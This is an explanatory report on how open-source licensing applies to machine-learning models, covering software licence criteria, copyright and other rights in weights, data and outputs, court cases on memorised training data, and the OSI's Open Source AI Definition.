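# Open-source licensing for machine-learning models and how it differs from software licensing

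## What an open source licence does for software, and what a model release contains

An open source licence gives anyone permission to use, study, change and share a work, rights that copyright law would otherwise reserve to its owner. Programmers began writing such licences in the 1980s, and software released under them now supports most of the internet. More recently, developers have released trained machine-learning models under the same licences or new ones based on them. The comparison with software also matters in public argument. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) opens with the open source pioneers of the 1980s. But a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and weights differ from source code in ways that affect what a licence can achieve.

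A programmer who receives a program under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which CERN's *O2 License Information* reproduces, also receives its source code. This is the text that programmers write and that a compiler translates into a form the computer can run. A distributor who passes on only the compiled form must make the source available too, including the scripts that build and install the program. The programmer can read the code, change it, rebuild the program and give the result to others.

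The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) gives anyone who downloads a model's weights under it a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free right to copy, modify and distribute them. It doesn't entitle the downloader to anything else, so access to training data or training code depends on what the developer chose to publish. The US company Reflection AI, for example, released its model Beam under this licence. Beam's weights, 501 billion numbers, appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 16 October 2026, according to FutureSearch. Reflection also published its recipes for post-training, the later stages of training, as Deutscher reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (2026).

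Some of this difference would exist even if the second file were an ordinary program. Apache-2.0 does not require anyone to supply source code for software either, so a company may lawfully ship an Apache-licensed program only in compiled form. The rest of the difference comes from the weights.

### How a licence turns copyright into permission

In most countries copyright begins when an author fixes a work in some lasting form, and US law has treated programs as literary works since 1980. Anyone other than the copyright owner needs permission to copy, change or distribute a program. An open source licence gives that permission in advance, on stated conditions.

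The preamble to the GPL describes two steps, in which the developer asserts copyright in the software and then offers the licence. Anyone may receive and run the program without accepting the licence. Only the licence permits people to modify the program or pass copies to others, so a person who does either without accepting it infringes copyright. The system therefore works without signatures. Each new recipient gets a licence directly from the original licensors, however long the chain of copies. A violation automatically ends the violator's permission, but a first-time violator who corrects the violation within 30 days of a copyright holder's notice regains it permanently.

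All of this presupposes a copyright to assert. For source code that is rarely in doubt; for weights it is unsettled.

### What the licence has to permit

Two organisations set the usual tests for whether a software licence is free or open source. The older is the Free Software Foundation, which the programmer Richard Stallman founded in the 1980s and which publishes the GPL. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms:

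- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of your modified versions.

The numbering starts at zero because there were already three freedoms around 1990, when the Foundation added the freedom to run the program and judged it more basic than the rest. The list is often shortened to use, study, modify and share. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code. Freedom 0 lets users run the program for their own purposes, and a developer who distributes it has no right to impose other purposes on them. The freedoms don't concern price, so a distributor may charge for copies. A licence that excludes commercial use does not qualify.

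The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond founded in the 1990s, judges licences by the ten criteria of its Open Source Definition (OSD). The current version is 1.9, from March 2007. The OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) prints this version with the reason for each criterion. Several of the criteria are difficult to apply when the licensed work is a model.

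Criterion 2 requires the program to include source code, in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it. Deliberately obscured code and the intermediate output of a translator do not count. Criterion 3 requires the licence to allow modifications and derived works, and to let people distribute them under the original terms. Criterion 9 stops a licence from restricting other software distributed with the licensed program, for instance on the same disc.

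Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group, and criterion 6 forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour. For example, the OSI says a licence may not bar use in a business or for genetic research. The OSI says it intended criterion 6 to prevent licences that kept companies from using open source programs, but the wording is much broader and has no exception for harmful uses. A licence that forbids using a model for surveillance would therefore fall outside the definition, whatever the motive. Under criterion 5, a licence may remind users of export-control law but may not itself incorporate the restrictions.

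Criterion 2 also means that an approved licence is not enough to make a program open source. If a company ships a program under the OSI-approved Apache licence but only in compiled form, the product fails the definition because the package does not include the source code.

### Permissive and copyleft licences

Open source licences fall into two families, depending on what they require of people who redistribute the work. Apache-2.0 is permissive. Anyone who redistributes the work must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and carry over the contents of any NOTICE file. They may license their modifications, or the modified work as a whole, under different terms, and may keep its source code secret. This is why much proprietary software contains permissively licensed code.

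The GPL is a copyleft licence. The Free Software Foundation describes copyleft as the rule that people who redistribute a program cannot add restrictions that deny others the central freedoms. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program must license the entire work under the GPL and supply its source. This duty applies only to distribution, so a company may modify a GPL program for its own use without publishing anything. Under version 3, it may also let outsiders use the modified program over a network, because this does not count as distribution if they don't receive a copy.

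Permissive and copyleft licences both satisfy the four freedoms and the Open Source Definition (OSD). They differ in whether someone who redistributes the software can withhold those freedoms from the next recipient.

### What happens when someone breaks a condition

The leading US case on the force of these conditions concerned model railway software. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project whose program, DecoderPro, lets hobbyists configure the chips that control model trains. Anyone could download it for free under the Artistic License, an early open source licence. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing product, Decoder Commander, which incorporated files from DecoderPro but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the licence and any description of what had changed. Jacobsen sued for copyright infringement and asked for a preliminary injunction, an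 order to stop the conduct while the case continued. The district court refused because it considered the licence intentionally broad and ignoring the notice requirements at most a breach of contract.

The classification affected the claimant's chance of getting an injunction, which requires irreparable harm. Under the case law that governed the dispute, courts presumed such harm when copyright infringement was likely, but not for a breach of contract. Damages were a poor substitute because, as both sides conceded before the appeal court, those for breach of contract might be impossible to calculate.

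On 13 August 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit vacated the refusal in a precedential opinion (Federal Circuit, *Opinions/Orders posted*). Writing for the court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Hochberg (2008) distinguished conditions, which limit the scope of the permission, from covenants, which are promises made alongside it. Breaking a covenant is a breach of contract, but a licensee who breaks a condition has acted outside the permission, and the owner can sue for copyright infringement. The Artistic License said that it stated the conditions for copying, and it granted its rights "provided that" the user complied, which typically creates a condition under California contract law.

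Katzer had also argued that an author who charges nothing has no economic interest for copyright to protect. The court disagreed because attribution sends users back to the original project, where some become contributors. Berquist (2008), in *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses May Constitute Copyright Infringement*, concluded that the ruling clarified and strengthened the enforceability of public licences that specifically list their conditions.

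The case suggests that someone drafting a model licence should write the important terms as conditions. But the court did not find that Katzer had infringed, and it sent the question of an injunction back to the district court. Nobody disputed that Jacobsen held a copyright in the files, whereas a developer of weights may be unable to assume that it holds one. Without a copyright, the developer cannot claim infringement when someone breaks a condition and has to rely on contract instead.

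### The parts of a model release

Source code is usually text that people wrote, while a model release bundles several kinds of material. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which grades releases by completeness, classes each component as data, code or documentation and recommends different licences for the three classes. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) counts 17 items in this scheme. There are six main ones.

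| Part | What it is | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text, images or other examples from which the model learns | Developers collect, filter and mix it, then run preprocessing code that converts it into units the model can handle |
| Architecture | The design of the network: its layers, their sizes and their connections | Engineers write it as code before training begins |
| Training code | The programs and settings that run the training | Engineers write it |
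| Weights | The numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output | The training run computes them |
| Inference code | The program that loads the weights and runs the finished model | Engineers write it |
| Documentation | Model card (a summary of the model and its limits), technical report, test results | Developers write it, mostly after training |

The weights differ from the other items in the table because nobody writes them. Training usually begins with random values. The training code feeds in examples, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models are trained in several stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a language model with 16 billion parameters, describes six. The model is first pre-trained on a broad body of text,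 then mid-trained on a more selective mixture, then trained further to handle longer documents. The remaining stages are supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. At the end of each stage, the developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

Instella-MoE's developers released all of these checkpoints, together with the training code, settings, data mixtures and evaluation methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this whole sequence the "model flow" and describes a release that provides every stage, checkpoint and datapoint. An open-weight model, by contrast, is any model whose weights the public can download, and its developer may have published little beyond the final checkpoint. Software licences give little guidance on releases that combine code, data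 and weights, because they developed mainly around source code. Cross (2026) makes this point in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* when explaining why the Linux Foundation introduced a separate licence for models in 2025.

### Ways of changing a model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights. Compression reduces the memory and computation needed to run a model, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits or deleting weights that contribute little. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another without copying any weights.

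Outsiders routinely fine-tune models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces Zephyr-7B from the French company Mistral's Mistral-7B weights, through an intermediate version by a team at Hugging Face, to the same team's finished model. Anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or merges a model starts by copying somebody's weights, so a licence that controls copying has at least something to apply to. But a person can distil a model without copying its weights, by asking it questions and keeping the answers.

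### What counts as a model's source

The GPL, the OSD and Apache-2.0 all define source code as the preferred form for making modifications. For a program, that form is the text programmers edit and rebuild from, since few would choose to edit the compiled file. But when the Open Source Initiative set out to write a standard for AI, nobody could clearly say what the preferred form for modifying an AI system was, according to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

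There is a good argument that a model's weights are its source code, at least for people who adapt it. They work on the weights, and they need new examples and computing power but not the original training data. The Free Software Foundation holds that whatever form a developer changes in order to develop a program is the source code of that developer's version. By that test, the Mistral weights were source code for the team that made Zephyr, but hardly for Mistral, which had to choose data and write training code before it had any weights to change. Even the Zephyr team could not read the weights like a program's code. To fix a fault in a model, a developer usually runs more training and tests the result, because there is no faulty line to correct.

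The opposing argument is that weights are a compiled product. Apache-2.0 defines "object form" as anything produced by mechanically transforming a source form, and training is a computation that turns data and code into weights. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) public forum argued that if every compiled copy of the database program PostgreSQL vanished, anyone with the source could immediately rebuild it, but if all the weights of Llama, Meta's model family, vanished, nobody could rebuild them without the data and the training code. The OSI answers that training is unlike compiling because even a model's creators find it hard to repeat a training run reliably, whereas the compiled Linux kernel can be rebuilt from its source. That is a fair objection to the word "compile", but it doesn't show that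 an outsider could make even an approximate replacement without the data.

The disagreement persists because one side considers what a person needs to change the model, while the other considers what a person needs to make it again. With software, the same files serve both purposes, so there was no reason for the GPL to distinguish between them. It requires a distributor of compiled code to provide the source needed to generate and modify the program. If the GPL is applied to a file of weights, the distributor's obligations depend on whether weights count as object code or source code. If they are object code, the distributor must provide whatever source went into generating them, arguably including the training data. If they are source code, the distributor need not provide anything more, because the GPL treats a work in source form as its own source.

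There is less room for argument about the freedom to study. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) accepts that a person with only the weights can run a model privately and fine-tune it, but says they cannot fully investigate why it gave a particular output. It contrasts this with Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot it, which required the full dataset and the intermediate checkpoints. Few users of downloadable models have these materials. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the account of the training data that the OSI's 2024 definition for AI systems requires.

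## Finding out which rights exist in weights, code, data and outputs

A licence can pass on only the rights that the licensor holds. Checking these rights is quick for ordinary software, because copyright in the new code belongs to the programmers who wrote it or to their employer, and the licences of any borrowed libraries cover the rest. Checking a model release takes longer because different rights apply to its parts, the rights vary between countries, and the weights, usually the most valuable part, may carry no copyright.

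### The rights that might apply

Copyright protects original expression, such as the text of a program or a manual, but not the ideas and methods behind it. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, such as a new way of training a network, even if they came up with it independently. The EU and the UK each have a database right, which lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Trade secret law protects valuable information for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

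The table shows how secure each right was in late 2026.

| Part | Possible right | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copyright | Weak; no settled precedent | Weak; requires a human author's creative choices | Arguable, under a rule on computer-generated works |
| Weights | Database right | Does not exist | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Weights | Trade secret | Strong until publication, then none | Same as US | Same as US |
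| Training and inference code | Copyright | Secure if people wrote it | Secure if people wrote it | Secure if people wrote it |
| Architecture and training methods | Patent | Possible for a new technical method | Possible for a new technical method | Possible for a new technical method |
| Individual works in the training data | Copyright | Secure, but usually belongs to others | Same as US | Same as US |
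| Dataset as a whole | Copyright in selection and arrangement | Thin | Thin | Thin |
| Dataset as a whole | Database right | Does not exist | Secure for EU makers who invested substantially | Secure for UK makers who invested substantially |
| Documentation | Copyright | Secure if people wrote it | Secure if people wrote it | Secure if people wrote it |
| Outputs | Copyright | None without a human author | None without a human author's creative choices | Arguable, under the same rule as weights |

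A dataset can have two layers of copyright. The creators of the articles, songs or photographs in it own the copyright in each one. Whoever compiled the dataset may own a separate copyright in the selection and arrangement, but only if these involved some creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the labour of compiling a telephone directory was not enough for copyright protection.

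The database right protects investment and lasts 15 years. But in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice counted only investment in finding, checking and presenting existing material, not in creating it. Synthetic training data, which a developer generates with another model, is therefore unlikely to qualify. Eligibility also depends on nationality. A US company that publishes a dataset normally has neither the EU right nor the UK one, so a licence clause that purports to grant them has no effect.

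The EU database right is hard to apply to weights, even though they are an orderly collection of numbers and expensive to produce. The directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and the Court of Justice treats an item as independent only if it keeps some informative value when taken out of the collection. A single weight has no informative value on its own. Training also creates the numbers instead of gathering them, which is a second obstacle because the Court held in *William Hill* that investment in creating data does not count towards the right.

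Trade secret law protects weights well while they stay on the developer's servers. Publishing the weights ends that protection, and requiring people to fill in a form before downloading is unlikely to preserve it if anyone may do so. The developer can still keep secret whatever it leaves out of the release, such as the data mixture or the training code.

Publishing a model does not end patent rights that cover its use. Patents cover methods and devices, so no one can patent the weights as a set of numbers, but running a model may involve a patented method. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. A user may still need a patent licence, even for weights that are not protected by copyright. Apache-2.0 includes a patent licence, but it covers only patents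 that the contributors can license.

### Whether weights have a human author

US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office refused to register an image because the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named a machine as its sole author. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court left that position in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The case doesn't settle whether weights can be copyrighted, because Thaler disclaimed any human authorship, whereas a developer would say that its own staff were the authors.

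The argument against the developer's claim to copyright in the weights is that the training run sets them, not a person. A run from a different random starting point produces different numbers, and no engineer chooses or could predict any of them. Compiled software is also produced automatically, and a US appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copyright protects it, but a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in another form. Training code is a procedure for producing weights, and its text does not survive in them in this way. US copyright law expressly excludes procedures and methods of operation from protection.

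*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright protection. This is a prediction about what courts will do, and the paper accepts that there is no settled precedent. The paper is about model documentation and covers this point only briefly, relying on an article by the law scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley.

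The developer's best reply is that people shape the model through their choices before and during training. They design the network, filter the data, decide its proportions, write the rules that reward good answers, and pick a checkpoint. A camera also works automatically once someone presses the button, but in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light. On this view, the developer is the author of the model even though a computer carries out the training.

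The comparison has two difficulties. Sarony's choices are visible in the photograph, while a developer's choices appear mainly in how the model performs. The developer's choices are also mostly engineering decisions, such as raising the share of computer code in the data because test scores improve. In *Football Dataco v Yahoo! UK* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that choices dictated by technical considerations leave no room for the creative freedom that copyright requires, and that labour and skill don't make up for the lack of it.

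The developer's case is stronger when the human contribution is more personal. Suppose a writer composes several hundred dialogues to give a model a distinctive character, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. The dialogues are certainly protected by copyright. If the weights retain them closely enough to count as a copy, the writer also has a claim over the weights, but only over the part that reproduces the dialogues.

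An unusual UK rule may give developers copyright in model weights. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines the author of a computer-generated work as the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, which describes a model's developer well. But the rule applies only to certain categories, so the weights would have to qualify as a literary work, a category that includes tables and programs. Lawyers also disagree about how a work without a human author can meet the separate requirement of originality. In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on whether to abolish the rule.

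Some writers on licensing assume that copyright protects model weights. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) treats models as software dependencies and describes the law on distributing them inside applications as more settled than the law on training data. It warns that a model with no licence text may fall back to default copyright, under which only the author may use it. That is right for a program, but applying it to weights assumes that they have an author in the legal sense. The cases on open source conditions, such as *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concerned code that people had written.

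### What a licence can do if weights carry no copyright

If weights carry no copyright, a permissive licence still has nearly the same effect. A company that runs an Apache-licensed model didn't need copyright permission for the weights and can carry on as before. The developer cannot sue for infringement when someone removes the notices from the weights, which matters mainly for credit. The licence still governs the code and documentation, includes its patent grant, and covers users in any country whose courts decide that weights do carry copyright.

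Copyleft loses much more of its effect if nobody owns copyright in the weights, because a company then doesn't need the GPL's permission to modify or distribute them. It can fine-tune them and sell the result on closed terms. A clause that forbids surveillance or military use has the same problem, because a condition of a copyright licence restrains only people who need the licence.

That leaves contract, which requires agreement. Chae and colleagues point out that a separate acceptable-use policy, unlike an open source licence, needs a procedure for obtaining users' consent. US courts are sceptical of linked terms without clear notice. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked at the bottom of the retailer's web pages. A developer who makes each person click to accept the terms before downloading is in a better position to enforce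 them.

A contract generally binds only the people who made it. If the first downloader uploads the weights to another site, the developer can sue that person for breach, but someone who downloads that copy hasn't agreed to the contract. Copyright, by contrast, applies to everyone who copies the work.

Courts also vary in their willingness to enforce such contracts. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right could still restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. In the US, Henderson and Lemley have questioned whether contract terms can provide control that copyright law does not.

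A developer who mainly wants people to use the model can therefore choose a permissive licence without first settling the authorship question. One who wants modified versions to stay open, or wants to ban certain uses, should draft a licence that works whether or not copyright covers the weights. The important terms should be copyright conditions, with an acceptance step that also makes them a contract. US law probably gives the weights no copyright, but a recipient who ignores the licence for that reason takes a risk if the product will also be sold in the UK.

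### Other people's works inside the weights

Even if a developer owns no copyright in a model's weights, publishing them can infringe someone else's copyright if the model has memorised training data. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. They argue that such a model is itself a "copy" in copyright law and that the copying happens in training. They also say that whether the text later appears in an answer depends on the design of the system around the model.

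A company that runs a chatbot can block memorised song lyrics before they reach the user. Someone who downloads open weights doesn't have to run the company's filter, so the developer has to limit memorisation during training, for instance by removing duplicates from the data.

#### GEMA v. OpenAI

The first European judgment on the point came from the Munich Regional Court on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German collecting society for musical rights, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court largely upheld the claims for an injunction, information and damages. The court dismissed a claim that the chatbot had violated the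 authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The court found two separate acts of copying, one in the model and one in its answers. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court inferred that the model contained the texts because they were too long and complex, and their overlap with the answers too great, for coincidence. German law already treated compressed files and thumbnails as copies, and the court saw no difference in principle between storing a work in weights and storing it on a hard drive. A stored work counted as a copy if someone could make it perceptible again, with some probability, using suitable tools.

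This also matters to people who only host or run a model. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. The order binds only OpenAI, but by the same reasoning, if a file of weights contains a copy of a song, so does every server that stores the file. The law firm Härting warns in *GEMA wins against OpenAI* that companies using such a model can also face injunctions and claims for damages.

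The judgment isn't final. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026. That day, the regional court largely sided with GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that this ruling was not final either.

#### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The High Court in London reached a different result on 4 November 2025, a week before the GEMA judgment, in a case about a model whose weights anyone could download. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. By trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty therefore abandoned its claims about training and outputs, which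 also ended its database right claim.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import, possess or deal in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that Stability's import of the weights into the UK was unlawful because making them there would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). According to the law firm CMS, the court found that a model can in principle be an "article", but that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not embody copies of Getty's works.

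In December 2025 the judge in the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal, describing the issue as a pure question of law that no court had considered before and on which reasonable lawyers may differ. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. It took the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

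If Getty's reading is correct, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK because of how its developer trained it abroad, even if none of the training images remain in it. A British company that downloads the weights would then have to check how the model was trained as well as what the weights contain. The company would still have a defence if it neither knew nor had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy.

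#### How far the two rulings conflict

The judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA showed the Munich court that particular models output particular lyrics. Getty's surviving claim depended on how Stability had made the weights, and did not require them to contain its photographs. A court could accept both decisions and hold that a model contains copies only of the works it has memorised.

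US law has not settled when a model contains a copy of a work, and more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending there. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find the statute and the case law largely unhelpful. They expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. This test is narrower than the Munich court's, under which some probability of retrieval was enough. Lemley has represented AI developers in some of the lawsuits, but according to the article he had no clients as of July 2026.

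Under the extraction test, the same file could be lawful with respect to one book and unlawful with respect to another. The result would also depend on how hard people try to extract the text, and once a model is published, they can try as many times as they like.

### Why clearing training data differs from clearing a software dependency

When programmers add a library to a program, they find its licence, check that the terms suit them and keep the notices. The library's owner grants the permission, which under a licence such as Apache-2.0 applies in every country. If the terms prove unsuitable, the programmers can remove the library and rebuild the program.

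Much of what developers collect from the web comes with no such permission, so they rely on legal exceptions. In the US this means fair use, which courts decide case by case. Jewitt and colleagues contrast two 2025 decisions, *Kadrey v. Meta*, which went in the developer's favour, and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, which did not. Ross had trained a legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' own service, Westlaw. An appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026).

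EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works. It applies if the user has lawful access to the works and the rightholder has not opted out. Whether it covers training a model is disputed. In the GEMA case, the court applied it to copying during the preparation of training data but not to the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

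Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, addressed model training on 3 November 2026 in a case between the Hungarian publisher Like Company and Google (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He considers that training involves reproducing protected works, and sees no conflict between the EU's text and data mining exception and the normal exploitation of those works. But he calls some of these views provisional and advises the Court not to answer the questions on training, since nothing indicates that Google trained on Like Company's articles. The UK's equivalent exception covers only non-commercial research.

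An exception therefore protects the developer only in a particular country and on particular facts, while the weights are distributed worldwide. A dataset's licence doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the rights the compiler holds, and the compiler of a web archive doesn't own the rights in the pages. The licence text is also often missing. Jewitt and colleagues audited 1,015 datasets labelled with a permissive licence and found the full licence text in only 3.5%.

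Rights problems are also harder to fix in a model than in software. If a songwriter objects after release, the developer has no lyrics file to delete from the weights. It can retrain the model without the song or try to suppress the song by further training, but neither changes the copies already downloaded. People who have those copies can't rely on the model's licence to cover the song, because the developer had no authority to license it. Apache-2.0 disclaims any warranty of title or non-infringement. Software users accept the same disclaimer, but they can usually inspect the source for borrowed code. Someone with only the weights has to test the model for memorised text or rely on what its developer discloses about the data.

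### Rights in outputs

Version 3 of the GPL covers a program's output only if the output contains enough of the licensed work to count as a covered work. A text editor's licence therefore gives its author no claim on the novels people write with it. The same approach suits models. In the US, text or images that a model produces without sufficient human contribution have no copyright, so neither the developer nor the user has any to license. A person who substantially edits or arranges the output can own that contribution. In the UK, the rule on computer-generated works might give copyright to the person who made the necessary arrangements, but it is unclear whether that is the developer or the user who wrote the prompt.

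A developer who wants to stop people from training rival models on its outputs must therefore normally rely on a contract with them. The developer can still be liable for outputs in which it owns no rights. Getty won a narrow part of its case against Stability because some of Stable Diffusion's images carried versions of Getty's watermarks, which infringed its trade marks. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* notes that the judge held Stability responsible, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because Stability had controlled the training data.

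## Deciding which parts to publish, and judging whether a model is open source

Once a developer knows which parts of a model it has the right to license, it has to decide which to publish. Software projects rarely face this choice, because the source code gives other programmers nearly everything they need. Many model developers publish the weights, keep the data and training code private, and still call the model open source.

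The Open Source Definition concerns programs, so it doesn't settle whether they are right. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative therefore published version 1.0 of a separate Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which was still current on 1 December 2026, according to the site menu of the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026).

### Applying the OSI's definition

The OSAID starts from the four freedoms and, like the OSD, requires the preferred form for making modifications. For machine learning, this must include weights, code and information about the data. Someone judging a release can proceed as follows:

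1. Establish what the developer is calling open source. The requirements are the same for a complete system, a model or a file of weights, so a developer who publishes only the weights doesn't face an easier test.
2. Check that the terms on the weights let anyone use, study, modify and share them for any purpose. A copyleft condition is acceptable.
3. Look for the complete code under an OSI-approved licence. This includes the code that filtered the data, the training code with its settings, the code for testing, the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can handle) and the inference code.
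4. Read the information about the training data and ask whether a skilled person could use it to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third step is stricter than the rule for software, since an open source program is allowed to depend on a proprietary compiler. The Open Source Initiative justifies the difference by pointing out that compilers follow common standards and training code does not, so others could not repeat the training without the developer's code.

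The fourth step is the hardest to apply. The developer must describe all the data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. But the OSAID doesn't define how similar a system must be to count as "substantially equivalent". Few outsiders could test this themselves, because training a large model costs millions of dollars. In practice they have to judge whether the description leaves out anything another team would need to build such a system.

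The OSI reviews licences but doesn't certify individual AI systems. While it was drafting the definition, however, volunteers tested about a dozen models against it. Five passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral were among those that failed. The last three carried permissive licences, either Apache-2.0 or MIT, so they must have failed because of missing parts.

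### The data a developer may hold back

The OSI sorts training data into four classes according to what the developer can legally do with it.

| Class | What it is | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and pass on | The data itself |
| Public | Data that anyone can inspect while it remains available | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Data that other people can get, possibly for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
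| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot pass on, such as personal information | A detailed description |

The duty to hand over open data appears only in the OSI's FAQ. The OSAID itself requires a list of publicly available data and where to obtain it, so a link to someone else's copy seems to be enough. Such links can stop working. For example, Pythia's training set, the Pile, contained a collection of pirated books called Books3, which its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. The OSI requires a description of the data partly to guard against this risk.

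The OSI allows unshareable data because it wants open source AI to exist in fields such as medicine. Privacy law may stop a hospital from publishing patient records, but the hospital can describe them well enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. Some Indigenous knowledge is also protected in ways that don't fit open licences. And a developer may be confident that its own country's law lets it use a work, but unable to promise that recipients elsewhere can use it too.

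That last reason covers not only hospital records but also the copyrighted text that most large language models learn from, which their developers may be allowed to use but not to redistribute. Developers decide for themselves which data they cannot share, and the OSI does not check. They must still disclose where that data came from, so a company that trained on pirated books would have to admit it. With so many copyright lawsuits pending, this is probably one reason few companies meet the requirement.

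### "OSI-approved terms" for weights

The OSAID requires "OSI-approved licenses" for code but only "OSI-approved terms" for weights and data information. The OSI chose the broader word because nobody yet knows which legal instrument makes weights free, or whether they need one. The developer must still state explicitly that the weights are freely available to everyone. Terms that restrict use don't qualify, because the OSI says it will approve only terms that guarantee all four freedoms.

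The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open Source When We Say So*, objects to the words "OSI-approved" in the OSAID. The OSD never mentioned the OSI, and a program could be open source before the OSI had considered its licence. The OSI has refused to approve some licences that met the definition because they duplicated popular ones. Under the OSAID, by contrast, if a developer published all the data, code and weights under a new licence that let anyone do anything, the release would not be open source AI until the OSI approved that licence. Mitchell thinks the drafters may not have noticed this consequence.

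This reading is fair, but it matters mainly to people who write new licences. A developer who uses Apache-2.0 for both code and weights avoids the problem.

### Whether the freedoms depend on the data

The OSI does not require developers to release all their training data, largely because volunteer groups in the drafting process concluded that the code for training and data processing was more important for modifying a model than the data. The OSI also feared that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to models trained only on open data, a niche it called "tiny", while proprietary developers kept using everything else.

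A contributor to the OSI forum thread *Training data access* argued that copyright exceptions let people train on works they couldn't redistribute, and that open source developers would lose the benefit of those exceptions if they had to supply their training data. Mozilla welcomed the OSAID partly because it doesn't disqualify a large amount of otherwise open development.

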